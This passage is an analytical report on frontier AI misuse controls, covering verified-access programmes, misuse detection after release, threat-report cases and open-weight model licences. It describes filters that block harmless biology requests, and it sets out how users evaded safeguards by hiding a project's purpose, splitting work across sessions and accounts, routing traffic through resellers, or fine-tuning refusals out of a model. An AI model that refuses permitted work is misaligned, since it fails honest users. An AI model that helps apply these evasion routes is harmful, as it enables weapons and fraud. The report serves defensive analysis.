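At every tier, Anthropic prohibits the mass destruction of data or devices, attacks that overload a service, physical damage, extortion, election interference and any request with a stated malicious purpose. It can narrow or withdraw access if it sees activity that violates its policies. It also warns that approved users may still be refused or blocked when doing permitted work.

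OpenAI has a programme called Trusted Access for Cyber. George Liu, who enrolled in it and then applied to Anthropic's programme, calls the two similar (Liu, in *Anthropic Trusted Access For Claude Mythos 5.1 & Fable 5.1*). AppSec Santa (2026), a security newsletter, reported that on 30 April OpenAI restricted GPT-5.4-Cyber, a model for security work, to verified defenders. By June, only vetted researchers, governments and corporate partners had unrestricted access to OpenAI's cyber models, according to Axios.

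### Verified access for biology

Anthropic's Life Sciences Verification Program gives professionals in the field access to Mythos, Opus and Sonnet models with looser biology filters. All other safeguards stay in place, so a vaccine researcher who joins still cannot use Mythos to write exploits. Anthropic developed the program with the US government and had enrolled the first participants by the time it launched Mythos 5.1.

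OpenAI runs a special access programme for life-science research. It assesses each applicant's biosafety and security controls as well as the intended use. Approved institutions get more detailed answers on dual-use subjects, but OpenAI still blocks help with turning a biological agent into a weapon and monitors for abuse. It also offers approved customers a separate life-sciences model, GPT-Rosalind.

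The idea also has support outside the large developers. *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (Carter and Butchello, 2026) proposes a scheme in a paper for NTI, a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats. Andy Weber, a former Pentagon official responsible for defence against nuclear and biological weapons, told The New York Times that only trusted researchers should be able to use AI tools capable of this level of biological research. He wants to keep the tools from scientists in Russia, China and North Korea, countries he says are still developing banned biological weapons.

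A biologist's plans are harder to check than a security tester's. The owner of a computer system can confirm that a test is authorised, but a family of viruses has no owner who could authorise research on it. A university can confirm that a scientist works in a suitable laboratory and that a safety committee has approved a project, but it cannot easily confirm what the scientist will do with a model's answer that could also be used to cause harm.

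### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 12 June 2026, three days after the launch, the US Commerce Department used export controls to bar Anthropic from giving any foreign national access to Fable 5 or Mythos 5. Fortune (2026) reported that the order covered foreign nationals living in the United States and Anthropic employees who were not citizens. Anthropic could not quickly tell which of its users were American, so it switched off both models for everyone.

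The government reportedly believed it had a way around Fable's safeguards, and treated the model's cyber abilities as an export risk. Anthropic replied that the problem was "relatively simple" and that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, already offered the same capability (devtake's *Days after opening Fable 5 to the public, a US government order*). Both accounts could be accurate. Anthropic found no universal jailbreak in 1,000 hours, but a narrower one could still unlock a single modest ability, and officials might fear that a better one would follow. The method does not appear to be public, so outsiders cannot tell how serious the jailbreak was.

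In late June the government allowed Anthropic to restore Mythos 5 first, for a set of American organisations, while Fable 5 stayed off, although Mythos had fewer safeguards. Fortune inferred that officials were still wary of making the technology widely available, even with Anthropic's filters. They apparently trusted a short list of known users more than classifiers that had to work on everyone.

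The government then lifted the restrictions on both models, and Anthropic restored Fable 5 to its customers on 1 July (*Fable's Return and Fallout*). Mythos 5 remained limited to approved US organisations, according to ERP Today's *life sciences AI*. Anthropic still works with the US government to review every application for Specialized Access.

The order was a poor fit for the danger it addressed because it depended on nationality. It excluded a Canadian engineer protecting an American hospital but not an American criminal. Under verified access, the company at least considers a person's job. It must also collect the identity records that Anthropic lacked in June. Techzine reported that, under a revised policy for consumers, Anthropic may store a scan of a user's ID, a photo or video, and a template of the user's face, which some jurisdictions treat as biometric data.

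### Honest users who get blocked

Users complained loudly about Fable's biology filters. The filters blocked some users' harmless requests and stopped their sessions halfway through a task, and one user joked after the August update that the model "still refuses to answer how babies are made", according to The Next Web's *‘Access versus catastrophe’*.

Anthropic replies that it had to choose between releasing Fable with crude filters and delaying it for everybody by weeks or months. This is a good defence of the first few weeks, since programmers could use the model while the company improved the biology filters. It is weaker for professional biologists, whose research questions still went to Opus after the update. They can use the full model only through the verification programme, so the fairness of the arrangement depends on how easily they can join it.

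Some security researchers have gained approval easily. In the programme's early months, before Anthropic added the stricter tiers, an AppSec Santa contributor had work blocked by Claude one morning and received approval that afternoon. Red Team applications now take longer than the two-week target because of high demand, and a tester in the middle of an engagement may not be able to wait.

### Whether the programmes favour large institutions

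A large bank can fill in the forms without much trouble because it has a compliance department, a registered business and audited security. An independent researcher who writes exploits cannot get Red Team Access, however skilled. OpenAI tells institutions that want to join its life-science programme to ask their account representative for an application, which favours customers large enough to have one. When Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1, it also limited access to American organisations, though it said it was working with the government to admit partners abroad.

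Anthropic has tried to keep the first tier, Defense Access, open. It covers Mythos 5.2, and individuals with a paid plan can apply, including people who maintain free software or hunt for bugs. A small testing firm can qualify for Red Team Access if it has a recent credit in its own name for finding a publicly catalogued flaw. Without such a credit, it needs at least a year of business registration, two certified testers, recent evidence of its work and public information about its services. These conditions would exclude many start-ups but few established small firms.

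Other people can benefit from Mythos indirectly through Claude Security, a product that uses it to scan code and suggest repairs for a person to review. Anthropic has also set up a $35 million fund for securing open-source software. Anthropic's *Expanding our support for scientists* (2026) announces free or discounted subscriptions for 10,000 researchers, but these subscriptions do not lift the biology filters.

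The objection would be easier to judge if the companies published how many people apply, how many they reject, and how results differ by country and size of organisation. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI appears to have done so.

### When a verified user is the danger

Credentials show what someone is able and allowed to do, but they don't guarantee good intentions. The FBI concluded that Bruce Ivins, a scientist at the US Army's biodefence laboratory, sent the anthrax letters that killed five Americans in 2001. Ivins died before any trial, and a scientific panel later found that the laboratory evidence alone could not prove the anthrax's origin. Still, a person in his position would probably have passed any check of qualifications and employer. Thieves could also take over a verified account.

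Anthropic's security rules mostly address theft. From 15 December, even Defense Access will require phishing-resistant logins and stop allowing long-lived digital keys. The limits on users make it easier to know who has the most dangerous access, and background checks may reveal some risky employees. Verified users also know that the company has their names and, in most cases, their prompts. This probably deters an ordinary employee tempted to misuse the model, but it would do less to deter someone who expects to be caught or doesn't care.

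Security writer Graham Helton compares the programme to banks' checks on their customers (*I'm Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content*). Banks learn what is normal for a customer, look for departures from it and examine risky customers more closely. Helton is unsure whether Anthropic's motive is safety or protection from lawsuits. The comparison also suggests a practical difficulty, since honest penetration testers routinely do things that look like crime.

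The filters that still apply to verified users are the most direct protection. A verified biologist at an OpenAI partner still cannot get help with weaponisation if the safeguards work as intended. The programme is meant to provide dual-use answers, and for those the developer relies on having chosen its users well. No published figures seem to show how often verified users have abused their access.

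### Why conventional weapons have no equivalent

Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI offers the public a programme that permits help with designing guns, missiles or armed drones. The existing programmes could not easily cover such work, because they relax filters but leave the usage policy in force. A verified security tester who asks Claude for missile guidance software still breaks Anthropic's ban on weapons development. Only government customers can negotiate an exception to the policy.

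Verified access would also make less difference for conventional weapons than for biology or cybersecurity. When Anthropic launched Fable 5, it switched users to a weaker model in some areas, but conventional weapons were not among them. Fable already writes code that steers a drone or recognises a lorry for anyone who does not reveal a forbidden purpose, so verified engineers would gain little.

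Verified access also has wider benefits in biology and cybersecurity, where thousands of hospitals, laboratories and software companies need to study pathogens or attack their own systems to protect people. Most lawful demand for military weapons comes from governments and their suppliers, and governments can negotiate contracts. A developer that opened weapons work to private applicants would take on legal and political risk for relatively few customers.

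Developers could check those applicants, since many countries license arms manufacturers and exports. But a licence only shows that a state permits a company to make or sell a weapon, and is little help in predicting whom the buyer will attack.

This leaves some defensive work without a route to approval. A small company that wants to build armed drones to shoot down other drones over a power station cannot apply to Anthropic for verified access, even if its government has licensed the project. It could ask OpenAI to approve the project as national security work, but OpenAI has published no list of qualifications to meet. Anthropic has been cautious about military links even in cybersecurity. In an October version of its *Cyber Verification Program*, the company said it took more care with organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or law enforcement customers, because they were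 more likely to pass on or repurpose what they received. The current version omits that explanation and lets government red teams apply.

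## Detecting misuse after release

Some users get past the filters, and some misuse looks harmless until somebody compares many conversations. Anthropic and OpenAI therefore keep looking for misuse after a model has answered, investigate what they find and close accounts.

### From a flag to a ban

Developers first search for misuse with automated tools. OpenAI's *Transparency & content moderation* (2026) lists classifiers, reasoning models, blocklists and hash matching, which compares a file's digital fingerprint with those of known illegal images. OpenAI also follows up reports from users. Anthropic's investigators also get leads from intelligence partners and public sources (Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence*). Anthropic has used software that summarises large numbers of conversations to find patterns of misuse.

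A person then reviews the flagged activity. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) explains that reviewers read the surrounding conversation and consider the user's behaviour over time, because an automated system can detect a warning sign without capturing the user's intent. If someone asks how quickly a poison acts, earlier messages may show that the question is for a detective novel. The reviewer can dismiss the flag, ban the user or send the case for closer investigation.

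Investigators also look for other accounts that the same person runs. OpenAI (2025) attributed a set of accounts used to develop malware to one Russian-speaking operator, after seeing evidence of the work in a Telegram channel for criminal groups.

Anthropic can respond to a violation by warning users, slowing down their access or suspending them instead of banning them. If an account seems to be in an unsupported country, such as China, Russia or Iran, or to be reselling Claude, Anthropic may demand proof of identity and ban anyone who fails to provide it. Both companies hear appeals, and both sometimes share what they learn with the authorities or other AI developers.

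### When to tell the police

OpenAI notifies the police when conversations indicate "an imminent and credible risk of harm to others". In June 2025 it applied an earlier, stricter version of this test to a user in Canada. Its automated system flagged the user's ChatGPT account, a reviewer examined it, and OpenAI banned the user for breaking its rules. OpenAI's vice president of global policy wrote to Canada's AI minister that the company did not refer the case to the police because it had not identified credible and imminent planning (O'Leary, 2026).

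Canadian police allege that the same person killed eight people and injured about 25 in the town of Tumbler Ridge in February 2026, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026). The suspect had also used a second ChatGPT account, which OpenAI discovered only after the suspect's name became public.

OpenAI's detector and its reviewer both worked in June 2025, but the ban did not keep the user off ChatGPT. The company has since loosened its test for reporting users to the police, and a user no longer needs to have discussed a target, a method and a time. O'Leary wrote that OpenAI would report the 2025 account if it found the account today. The looser test will also send the police to more people who would never have hurt anyone.

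### One malicious conversation in 100,000

Serious misuse is rare, which makes it hard to detect without accusing innocent people. Suppose 100 out of 10 million conversations with a model are malicious, and a detector catches 99% of those but wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest. It would flag 99 malicious conversations and about 10,000 innocent ones.

| | Malicious | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
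| Flagged | 99 | about 10,000 | about 10,099 |
| Not flagged | 1 | about 9,989,900 | about 9,989,901 |
| Total | 100 | 9,999,900 | 10,000,000 |

Only about one flag in 102 is correct. A company that banned every flagged user would punish roughly a hundred innocent people for each guilty one, so a person has to check each flag. At five minutes a case, this would take about 840 hours, or a full week's work for 21 people. Reviewers who see so many false alarms may also start dismissing real cases.

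Reducing false alarms would help much more than catching the one remaining malicious conversation, which would make little difference. If the detector wrongly flagged 0.01% of harmless conversations instead of 0.1%, it would raise about 1,000 false alarms, and reviewers could check all the flagged conversations in about 92 hours.

Counting flags by account also helps. Suppose the 10 million conversations come from 500,000 accounts with 20 conversations each, and five accounts produced all the malicious ones. If false alarms occur at random, about 9,900 honest accounts get at least one flag. Only about 94 get two or more, and on average fewer than one gets three. The five malicious accounts get about 20 flags each.

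In practice, false alarms cluster on people with dual-use jobs, such as virologists and penetration testers, so a person still has to review accounts with many flags. Spreading a project over many accounts also avoids this kind of check, because a hundred accounts with one malicious conversation each would look just like honest accounts flagged by mistake.

### Four cases

A group of engineers in northern Yemen used Claude to write guidance software for weapons. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), the company's September threat report, describes their three programmes: a guided rocket, a ballistic missile with a planned range of more than 2,000 km, and a family of missiles that included a hypersonic glider. The engineers ran several copies of Claude at once, with one writing code, another doing research and a third reviewing the code. Claude's safeguards blocked many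 of their requests, but others got through because the engineers hid the software's purpose and divided the work so that no single session revealed it.

Anthropic found the group through an internal investigation into suspected weapons development, but by then the engineers had test-fired a rocket. The test apparently failed, and within hours they asked Claude why. Anthropic has no evidence that they fielded a working weapon. The engineers had also built simulation tools that run offline without Claude, so the ban ended Claude's help with their programming but may not have stopped the work.

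In another internal investigation, Anthropic found a small team in Russia, probably freelancers, building a swarm of attack drones. The design fits the definition of an autonomous weapon because the drones' software could choose targets, including people, and order detonation without a human decision. The team used Claude to write and test the core software, trained an image-recognition model on combat footage from Ukraine, and loaded some of its code onto real circuit boards. Anthropic does not report that anyone flew the drones in combat. It linked nine accounts to the team, but eight did only ordinary freelance work. Each drone was to carry its own small language model, so a finished swarm would not have needed Claude, and Anthropic could have detected the project only during development.

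Some fraud is hard to recognise even for someone reading the chats. A Chinese app studio used Claude to play more than 4,700 invented people on over 20 dating apps, which it advertised as fully human. Users had a message quota and paid for more. In the two weeks of April 2026 that Anthropic examined, the personas talked to at least 25,000 people, some of whom told them about a serious illness. The studio's instructions to Claude read like those for an ordinary companion chatbot, and the payments did not appear in any chat. Anthropic says it often catches accounts like the studio's through general checks for account abuse, because most of them connect through known proxy networks, which disguise where traffic comes from.

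Evidence from outside the company can help identify the people behind an account. OpenAI's *Cyber Operation* (2025) describes a cluster of ChatGPT users who wanted help with phishing and computer scripts. Their activity overlapped with that of hacking groups that the security firms Proofpoint and Volexity had already described, and seemed to serve the needs of Chinese intelligence. Somebody had reportedly sent phishing messages from an email address that was also registered with ChatGPT, so at least part of the campaign had probably reached its victims before OpenAI banned the accounts.

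### Customers whose data the developer does not keep

Some business customers have a *zero data retention* agreement, under which the developer discards their prompts and the model's answers after processing them. Banks and law firms often want this because they handle confidential information. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* acknowledges that staff cannot review such content and that the existing safety systems assess each interaction separately. OpenAI also offers a second arrangement that keeps nearly all customer content out of its abuse-monitoring logs. Under either arrangement, a filter can still block a dangerous request, but OpenAI's investigators cannot look back and discover that twenty harmless-looking requests were all for the same missile.

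In *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*, Anthropic gave this problem as its reason for the 30-day storage rule on Fable and Mythos. Anthropic's *Covered Models* also applies the rule to customers who use those models through Amazon, Google or Microsoft, but temporarily exempts some customers' internal applications.

Eligible customers can still use Opus, Sonnet and Haiku with zero retention, and people used those models in all but one of the misuse cases in the September report. That is partly because Fable came out only in June and partly because its filters are stricter. Zhipu, a Chinese AI company, tried to copy Fable's hacking capabilities, gave up, and switched to Opus 4.6 and a rival company's model because it thought their safeguards were weaker.

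Both developers are looking for ways to detect patterns without reading confidential text themselves. Anthropic will leave the reading to the customer's own staff, while OpenAI is testing Private Safety Processing, which would send OpenAI a narrowly defined safety signal but not the content, as Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) reported. Such signals may be hard to act on. If most are false alarms, as in the example of the 10 million conversations, someone has to read the text to tell which are real, and OpenAI's staff would not have it.

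### Resellers and stolen keys

A reseller stands between the developer and the person using the model. In May 2026, Anthropic's biology filter blocked a request for help with a grant application that proposed altering the chikungunya virus, which causes fever and severe pain, in ways that affect how it spreads and evades the immune system. The applicants planned to do the work at a military research institute.

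Anthropic traced the request to a platform that served dozens of life scientists in countries where the company does not offer Claude. The platform sent its traffic through American servers and used a zero-retention service to hide the content. Its developer also built a fallback that sent a competitor's model the requests Claude would refuse. Anthropic does not assert that the scientists meant harm, and similar research could help produce a vaccine. The company banned the accounts and told the authorities and the other AI companies affected, but the operator regained access within days.

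Sometimes the user does not know which model is answering. Moonshot, a Chinese AI developer, secretly passed some of its customers' requests to Claude through thousands of fraudulent accounts. In one case, Claude received surveillance-camera records of a person under observation, while the customer believed that Moonshot's Kimi model was analysing them. Anthropic considers this customer likely to be affiliated with the Chinese military.

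Attackers can also use an access key stolen from a legitimate customer, so their traffic seems at first to come from that customer. Criminals who probably belonged to the extortion group ShinyHunters stole a key for an AI service and used it for about three weeks to attack other organisations. The key's owner may be better placed than the developer to notice that something is wrong.

### Work split between sessions and companies

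An Iranian user who was building spyware had 16 free Claude accounts. Claude refused nine out of ten openly malicious requests, but its safeguards worked less consistently when the user broke the project into small web-development tasks and spread them over later sessions.

A project divided between companies is even harder to detect, because neither developer has the other's logs. *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) noted that more and more of the groups OpenAI had banned appeared to be using several AI models. In a later case, ChatGPT refused to help a user linked to Chinese law enforcement plan a campaign to discredit Japan's prime minister, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Refused to Help Chinese Influence Operations* (2026). The user also asked it to edit status reports on a wider set of covert operations. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) cites a Chinese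 influence operator as an example of someone who used more than one AI model.

Developers can warn each other, as Anthropic did when it found that the dating-app studio was using other companies' models for photographs and suggested replies. Such warnings are not possible for models that people run on their own computers. For example, the person who wrote a Chinese program for choosing air-defence targets, including sites in Taiwan, was running such a model alongside Claude.

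Much of an operation may not involve AI. Antoniuk (2026), in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*, describes a fake research centre that Russian operatives ran in Latin America with some help from ChatGPT. Local employees, who apparently did not know who they were working for, produced much of what the centre published.

### Classified networks

Developers also have trouble seeing how governments use their models. Axios' *Anthropic* (2026) reported that Anthropic could not see what the Pentagon did with Claude. The public learned of Claude's use in the Maduro raid from the press, not from a threat report.

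OpenAI, which runs its own safety controls in the cloud, does not appear to have published results from its checks on the Pentagon. Even if its classifiers and staff with security clearances detect a violation, secrecy rules may prevent OpenAI from describing it publicly.

### What outsiders can learn

Threat reports contain details that outsiders could hardly get elsewhere, such as how people evade safeguards and how far a weapons project had advanced, but they do not show how common misuse is. Anthropic says that its cases "aren't typical misuse" and that it chose the most notable and novel ones. OpenAI had disrupted and reported on more than 40 networks by October 2025 (OpenAI, 2025), but nobody outside the company knows how many it missed. Anthropic's September report has a new category for conventional weapons. This may be because more people are using Claude to develop weapons, or because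 Anthropic started looking for them more carefully.

The number of bans is also hard to interpret. Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) counts 11.4 million banned accounts in the first half of 2026, nearly eight times the 1.45 million in the previous six months. This does not mean that misuse grew eightfold, because Anthropic also bans people who sign up from unsupported countries or break its terms of service, and it does not give separate totals for each reason. Companies that copy Claude's abilities can also inflate the total, since Alibaba alone used thousands of fake accounts.

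Anthropic received 398,000 appeals in the same half-year and overturned 42,000 bans, about one for every nine or ten appeals. This ratio doesn't measure the share of bans that were wrong, because some honest users never appeal and fraudsters can open another account instead of appealing. OpenAI publishes less on this subject. Its *Trust & transparency* gives figures for government data requests and child-safety reports, but not for bans or for users the company reported to the police over threats of violence.

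A developer could estimate how much misuse it misses by planting test cases. This would be more practical than reading a random sample, since in the example above a reviewer might have to read millions of unflagged conversations to find the malicious one that the detector missed. Testers could pretend to develop a missile, split the work over several accounts as a real group might, and see whether investigators notice. If the investigators caught 12 of 40 such projects, the company would have reason to think that it misses about 70% of similar ones. The estimate would be rough, because real offenders may be more careful or more careless than the testers. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI appears to have published such an estimate.

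There seems to be no public, independent audit of either company's system for detecting misuse. The outside organisations that began working inside OpenAI in November are to examine its safeguards and monitoring, possibly by testing them with planted cases. European law already requires some disclosure, but Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) covers content moderation and complaints only for certain features of the Claude.ai chatbot, so it gives little information about business customers who build Claude into their own products.

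The AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports about harm involving AI, includes O'Leary's letter about Tumbler Ridge. Databases like this gather scattered evidence in one place and do not rely on developers to choose the cases. But they contain only incidents that somebody noticed and made public, so they cannot show how often misuse occurs.

Security firms can sometimes confirm a particular case. Anthropic found that a Russian espionage group had used Claude in a campaign that included redirecting hotel guests' internet traffic to the group's servers and preparing malware for their devices. Microsoft had described the same method in July 2026, two months before Anthropic's report, which makes Anthropic's account more credible. An outside firm could not easily confirm the Russian drone project, because most of the known evidence is in Anthropic's records.

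## Open-weight models

Developers can monitor a model and ban its users only while it runs on servers that they or their partners control. They lose that control with an *open-weight model*, whose parameters (the numbers that training produces) anyone can download, run and alter. Examples include Meta's Llama, Alibaba's Qwen and models from the French company Mistral.

### What a download removes

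Filters are the easiest safeguard to lose. Someone who runs the model on their own computer can simply leave the classifier out.

Developers train open-weight models to refuse harmful requests, often the same ones that their rules forbid. Stanford CRFM's *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* (2024) found that the risks Meta trained Llama 2 to avoid corresponded closely to the prohibited uses in its licence. But the refusals are stored in the model's parameters, which users have and can change. With a little work, they can remove the refusals by *fine-tuning* the model, which means training it further, on examples in which it complies. *Deep Ignorance* (2025), a study of how to make open-weight models safer, calls this freedom to modify them the "defining challenge" for open-weight safety.

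Open-weight models are usually less capable than the best closed models, but the lag is short. *Deep Ignorance* put it at six to twelve months, and *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (October 2026) puts it at a few months. Blocking a dangerous ability in a closed model may therefore delay wider access to that ability by less than a year.

### What the licences allow

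Apart from the law, the only rules that still apply to a downloaded model are in its licence, which sets the terms for copying and using it. Meta's licence for Llama 4 still bans military use, though the company waives the ban for American agencies and their partners. The licence extends the ban to anything covered by US arms-export rules. It also forbids users to remove safety measures, so fine-tuning the model to stop it refusing requests is a breach. MiniMax, a Chinese developer, forbade support for any military purpose in a licence it introduced in 2026.

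Most of the other main licences do not restrict what a model is used for. Many developers use Apache 2.0 or MIT, standard software licences that allow any use, including in weapons such as missiles, as long as people keep the legal notices. Compare the Cloud's *Running Chinese Open-Weight AI Models Privately in a UK Organisation* reports, based on the licence files, that DeepSeek V4 and GLM-5.2 use MIT, while Qwen3 and Baidu's ERNIE 4.5 use Apache 2.0. Tencent chose Apache 2.0 for its Hy3 model, according to VentureBeat's *Tencent's Apache-licensed Hy3 takes on GLM-5.2 at half the size*, and IntuitionLabs' *Open-Weight AI Model Licenses* (2026) lists Mistral 3 under Apache 2.0 too. Brand and Lambert (2026), in *Latest open artifacts (#24)*, report that Google and Meta have also switched to Apache 2.0.

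OpenAI releases its gpt-oss models under the Apache 2.0 license, with a short usage policy that requires users to obey the law. This policy does little to restrict an army, because the army's own government writes much of the law that applies to it.

| Licence terms | Chinese | American | European |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forbid military use | MiniMax | Llama 4 | — |
| Forbid only unlawful use | — | gpt-oss | — |
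| Do not limit the purpose | DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2, Qwen3, ERNIE 4.5, Hy3 | Google's and Meta's models under Apache 2.0 | Mistral 3 |
| Add conditions for some businesses | Kimi K3, GLM-5.3 | — | Devstral 2 |

Some developers have adopted stricter licences (last row), but mostly to protect their income. Moonshot requires a commercial agreement from companies that sell access to Kimi K3 or fine-tune it for others. Zhipu wants to do a security review before any model-as-a-service company with annual revenue above $10 billion uses GLM-5.3 commercially. This rule could affect a large cloud company but not a drone workshop that runs its own copy. The programmer Simon Willison notes that Mistral withholds Devstral 2 from companies above a revenue limit.

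Even a clear ban on military use is hard to enforce. Meta would have to discover the breach and then sue in a court whose orders the user would obey, which rules out most foreign armies. Licence terms also get lost as people adapt a model and pass it on. *Software Licensing Beyond the Source Code* cites a February 2026 audit of models labelled with permissive licences on Hugging Face. The audit found that 95.8% lacked the required licence text and that the model's attribution notice reached the finished application in only 5.75% of cases. A ban on military use could be lost in the same way. It probably has most effect on established companies, where lawyers review the licence before a model is used.

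### Why weapons need local models

Fraudsters and hackers can work online, so a developer that blocks them at least denies them its best model. An autonomous weapon may have to work after the enemy has jammed its radio link, when it can't reach a model in the cloud. This is why OpenAI presents its cloud-only contract as a safeguard. But jamming also gives someone building such a weapon good reason to run a model on the weapon itself, which avoids the developer's monitoring.

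That model has to be small. Hy3 has 295 billion parameters and would take up nearly 150 gigabytes even if engineers compressed each one to half a byte. If a drone's computer has 16 gigabytes of memory and needs six for camera images and flight software, the remaining ten could hold a model of about 20 billion parameters. A larger computer would weigh more, cost more and drain the battery faster.

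GovAI's *General-Purpose AI and the Future of Drone Autonomy in Contested Environments* estimates that systems as capable as today's frontier AI will not fit on most drones for at least one to three years. Even then, they might be too slow or unreliable, since no general-purpose system yet matches a human drone pilot. GovAI expects armies to run the strongest models on remote computers or on a few large, expensive aircraft, and to use simpler systems on cheap drones.

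The rules of closed-model developers also encourage weapons builders to use open models. A drone company cannot fine-tune Claude or ChatGPT on military data, and both may refuse to write its code. The developers might also not let their models run in a combat zone, because an enemy who captured the hardware could steal the parameters. GovAI warns that the best open-weight models are Chinese, so American forces may have to choose between a Chinese model and a worse American one. It suggests that frontier companies give vetted defence firms coding tools with fewer guardrails, and consider selling models designed for small computers to the military.

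GovAI's proposal would give developers some say over who builds autonomous weapons. But a company that sold a model for use on drones that operate offline could not see or stop what the buyer did with it, much as if it had published the model's weights.

### What armed drones carry today

Most of the AI on drones now in combat is far simpler than a chatbot. CSIS's *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy* describes the Molniya, a Russian attack drone made of foam and plywood that initially cost about $300. An operator picks a target on the screen. If jamming then cuts the link, onboard software keeps following the moving shape that stands out from its background, though it cannot tell a tank from a tractor. Because a person chose the target, the Molniya is semi-autonomous as Directive 3000.09 defines the term. Russia reportedly launched about 2,200 Molniya-2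 drones in September 2025, compared with about 400 of the more sophisticated Lancet, which costs around $50,000.

The V2U goes further and, according to CSIS, searches for and selects targets itself using YOLOv5, a small, freely available vision model that finds objects in images. The model runs on a Jetson Orin, a compact Nvidia computer. V2Us that Ukraine intercepted in June and July 2025 had mobile-phone modems, but those from October and November had no communication equipment, so an operator could not choose or veto a target after launch.

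CSIS also cites an incident in May 2025, when seven V2Us left their planned route, circled over a group of vehicles and civilians, and attacked. This is weaker evidence of autonomy, because V2Us still had modems in June and an operator could have redirected the group. *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, an earlier CSIS study, concluded that true autonomy had not yet reached the battlefield in Ukraine. The main reason to revise that conclusion is the lack of modems in later V2Us.

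American forces also rely mostly on narrow systems. The Carnegie Endowment's *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military* finds that these systems mainly help people process data for intelligence, targeting and logistics, and that drones still need significant pilot involvement.

Rules for large language models therefore do not cover much of the software in today's autonomous weapons. Someone building a drone like the V2U might ask Claude for help with the code, as the Russian freelancers did, and Anthropic might notice. But the finished drone needs only a vision model that the builder can download and retrain.

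### Military uses of open language models

In the first well-known case, Reuters reported in 2024 that six Chinese researchers had used an early version of Meta's Llama to build ChatBIT, a chatbot for "dialogue and question-answering tasks in the military field". Two of their three institutions belonged to the Chinese military's leading research body, according to TweakTown's summary of the report. Meta's licence prohibited this use, but Meta could not prevent it. In *Metas Llama is used for military purposes*, heise online doubted that ChatBIT was very powerful, since it was based on Llama 2, which was already out of date.

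By 2025 the Chinese military had a strong domestic alternative in DeepSeek's models, which had a permissive licence. Jamestown Foundation's *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems* found dozens of military procurement documents from a six-month period for tools based on them. These are a tiny share of the roughly 25,000 notices posted on the procurement site each day, but they show that officers were trying to buy such tools, not just writing papers about them.

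Chinese military experts disagree about how useful DeepSeek is in the field. Some describe it as small enough for drones. Others, at an army academy for artillery and air defence, say its R1 model is far too large for small autonomous platforms. They add that a more compact version reasons less well and sometimes assigns targets too aggressively.

Announcements of finished weapons warrant caution. In February 2025, China's state arms company Norinco unveiled the P60, a military vehicle that can carry out combat-support operations by itself. TechCentral's *How Beijing’s army of robot dogs and AI drones could redefine warfare* (2025) reported that it was "powered by DeepSeek", but that could mean that a language model interprets spoken orders while other software drives. According to The Jerusalem Post, the Chinese military had also invited bids for robot dogs that would scout in packs, but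 Reuters could not establish whether anyone supplied them.

CSIS's *How Russia Is Reshaping Command and Control for AI-Enabled Warfare* says that Russian developers adapt foreign models, including Llama, Mistral and Qwen, for military use on closed networks. Its evidence suggests that language models play a small part so far. Russian military assessments rate image and sound analysis at 6 to 9 on a nine-point scale of technical readiness, but text analysis at only 1 to 3, and no certified military tool for analysing text is in use. Asia Times reports more definitely that developers have adapted Mistral and Llama to read intelligence reports in Svod, a new Russian system for combining battlefield information, which also uses the object-detection model YOLO to find targets in drone video.

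A closed model can also help someone build a local one. *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defense systems* (Baptista, 2026) describes a Reuters review of more than 80 Chinese papers and patents, which show widespread use of *distillation*, in which researchers train a small model on a stronger model's answers. For example, a Chinese military intelligence unit considered outside models unsuitable for classified work, so it had OpenAI's GPT-3.5 write summaries of software code and used them to train a Chinese model that ran inside military networks. OpenAI could have blocked the original requests if it had recognised them, but it had no control over the resulting model.

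### The case for open release

Researchers outside the large companies need access to a model's parameters to study how it works or how its safeguards fail. *Deep Ignorance* published its models so that others could test them.

Open models also make users less dependent on a few suppliers and their governments. When the US government restricted Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026, Anthropic switched both off for everyone. No government can switch off a copy of an open model that a Canadian hospital has already downloaded. Armed forces have relied on open software for years, and CSIS's *Defense Priorities in the Open-Source AI Debate* cites a finding that more than 96% of civil and military codebases contain it.

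This independence could affect how well a small country under attack can defend itself. Ukraine wants unmanned systems to replace soldiers in direct combat because it has too few people. A country in that position with no frontier AI company can train an open model on its own combat footage without asking a foreign company for an exception.

Russia also benefits from open-weight models, because sanctions cannot easily keep it from downloading them. It is not fully independent, however, because users can keep running a model they have downloaded but still depend on its developer for a better one. T-Bank, a large Russian bank, built its language models on Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. The Russia Program's *Russia Is Drifting from U.S. to Chinese Technological Dependency* argues that Chinese open models reduce Moscow's reliance on Washington by increasing its reliance on Beijing.

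### Safeguards that survive a download

If users can remove a model's refusals, a developer can try to keep the model from learning dangerous material in the first place. *Deep Ignorance* tested this by filtering text about biological threats out of the training data for language models with 6.9 billion parameters. The filtering took less than 1% of the total computation. The researchers then tried to teach the models this material by fine-tuning them on up to 300 million tokens of such text. The filtered models resisted this more than ten times as well as models with safeguards added after training, and the researchers saw no loss of unrelated abilities.

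A filtered model could still use dangerous information supplied in its prompt, for example by the user or from a web search. The researchers found that another technique, which disrupts the model's internal processing when it starts to produce harmful content, offered some additional protection.

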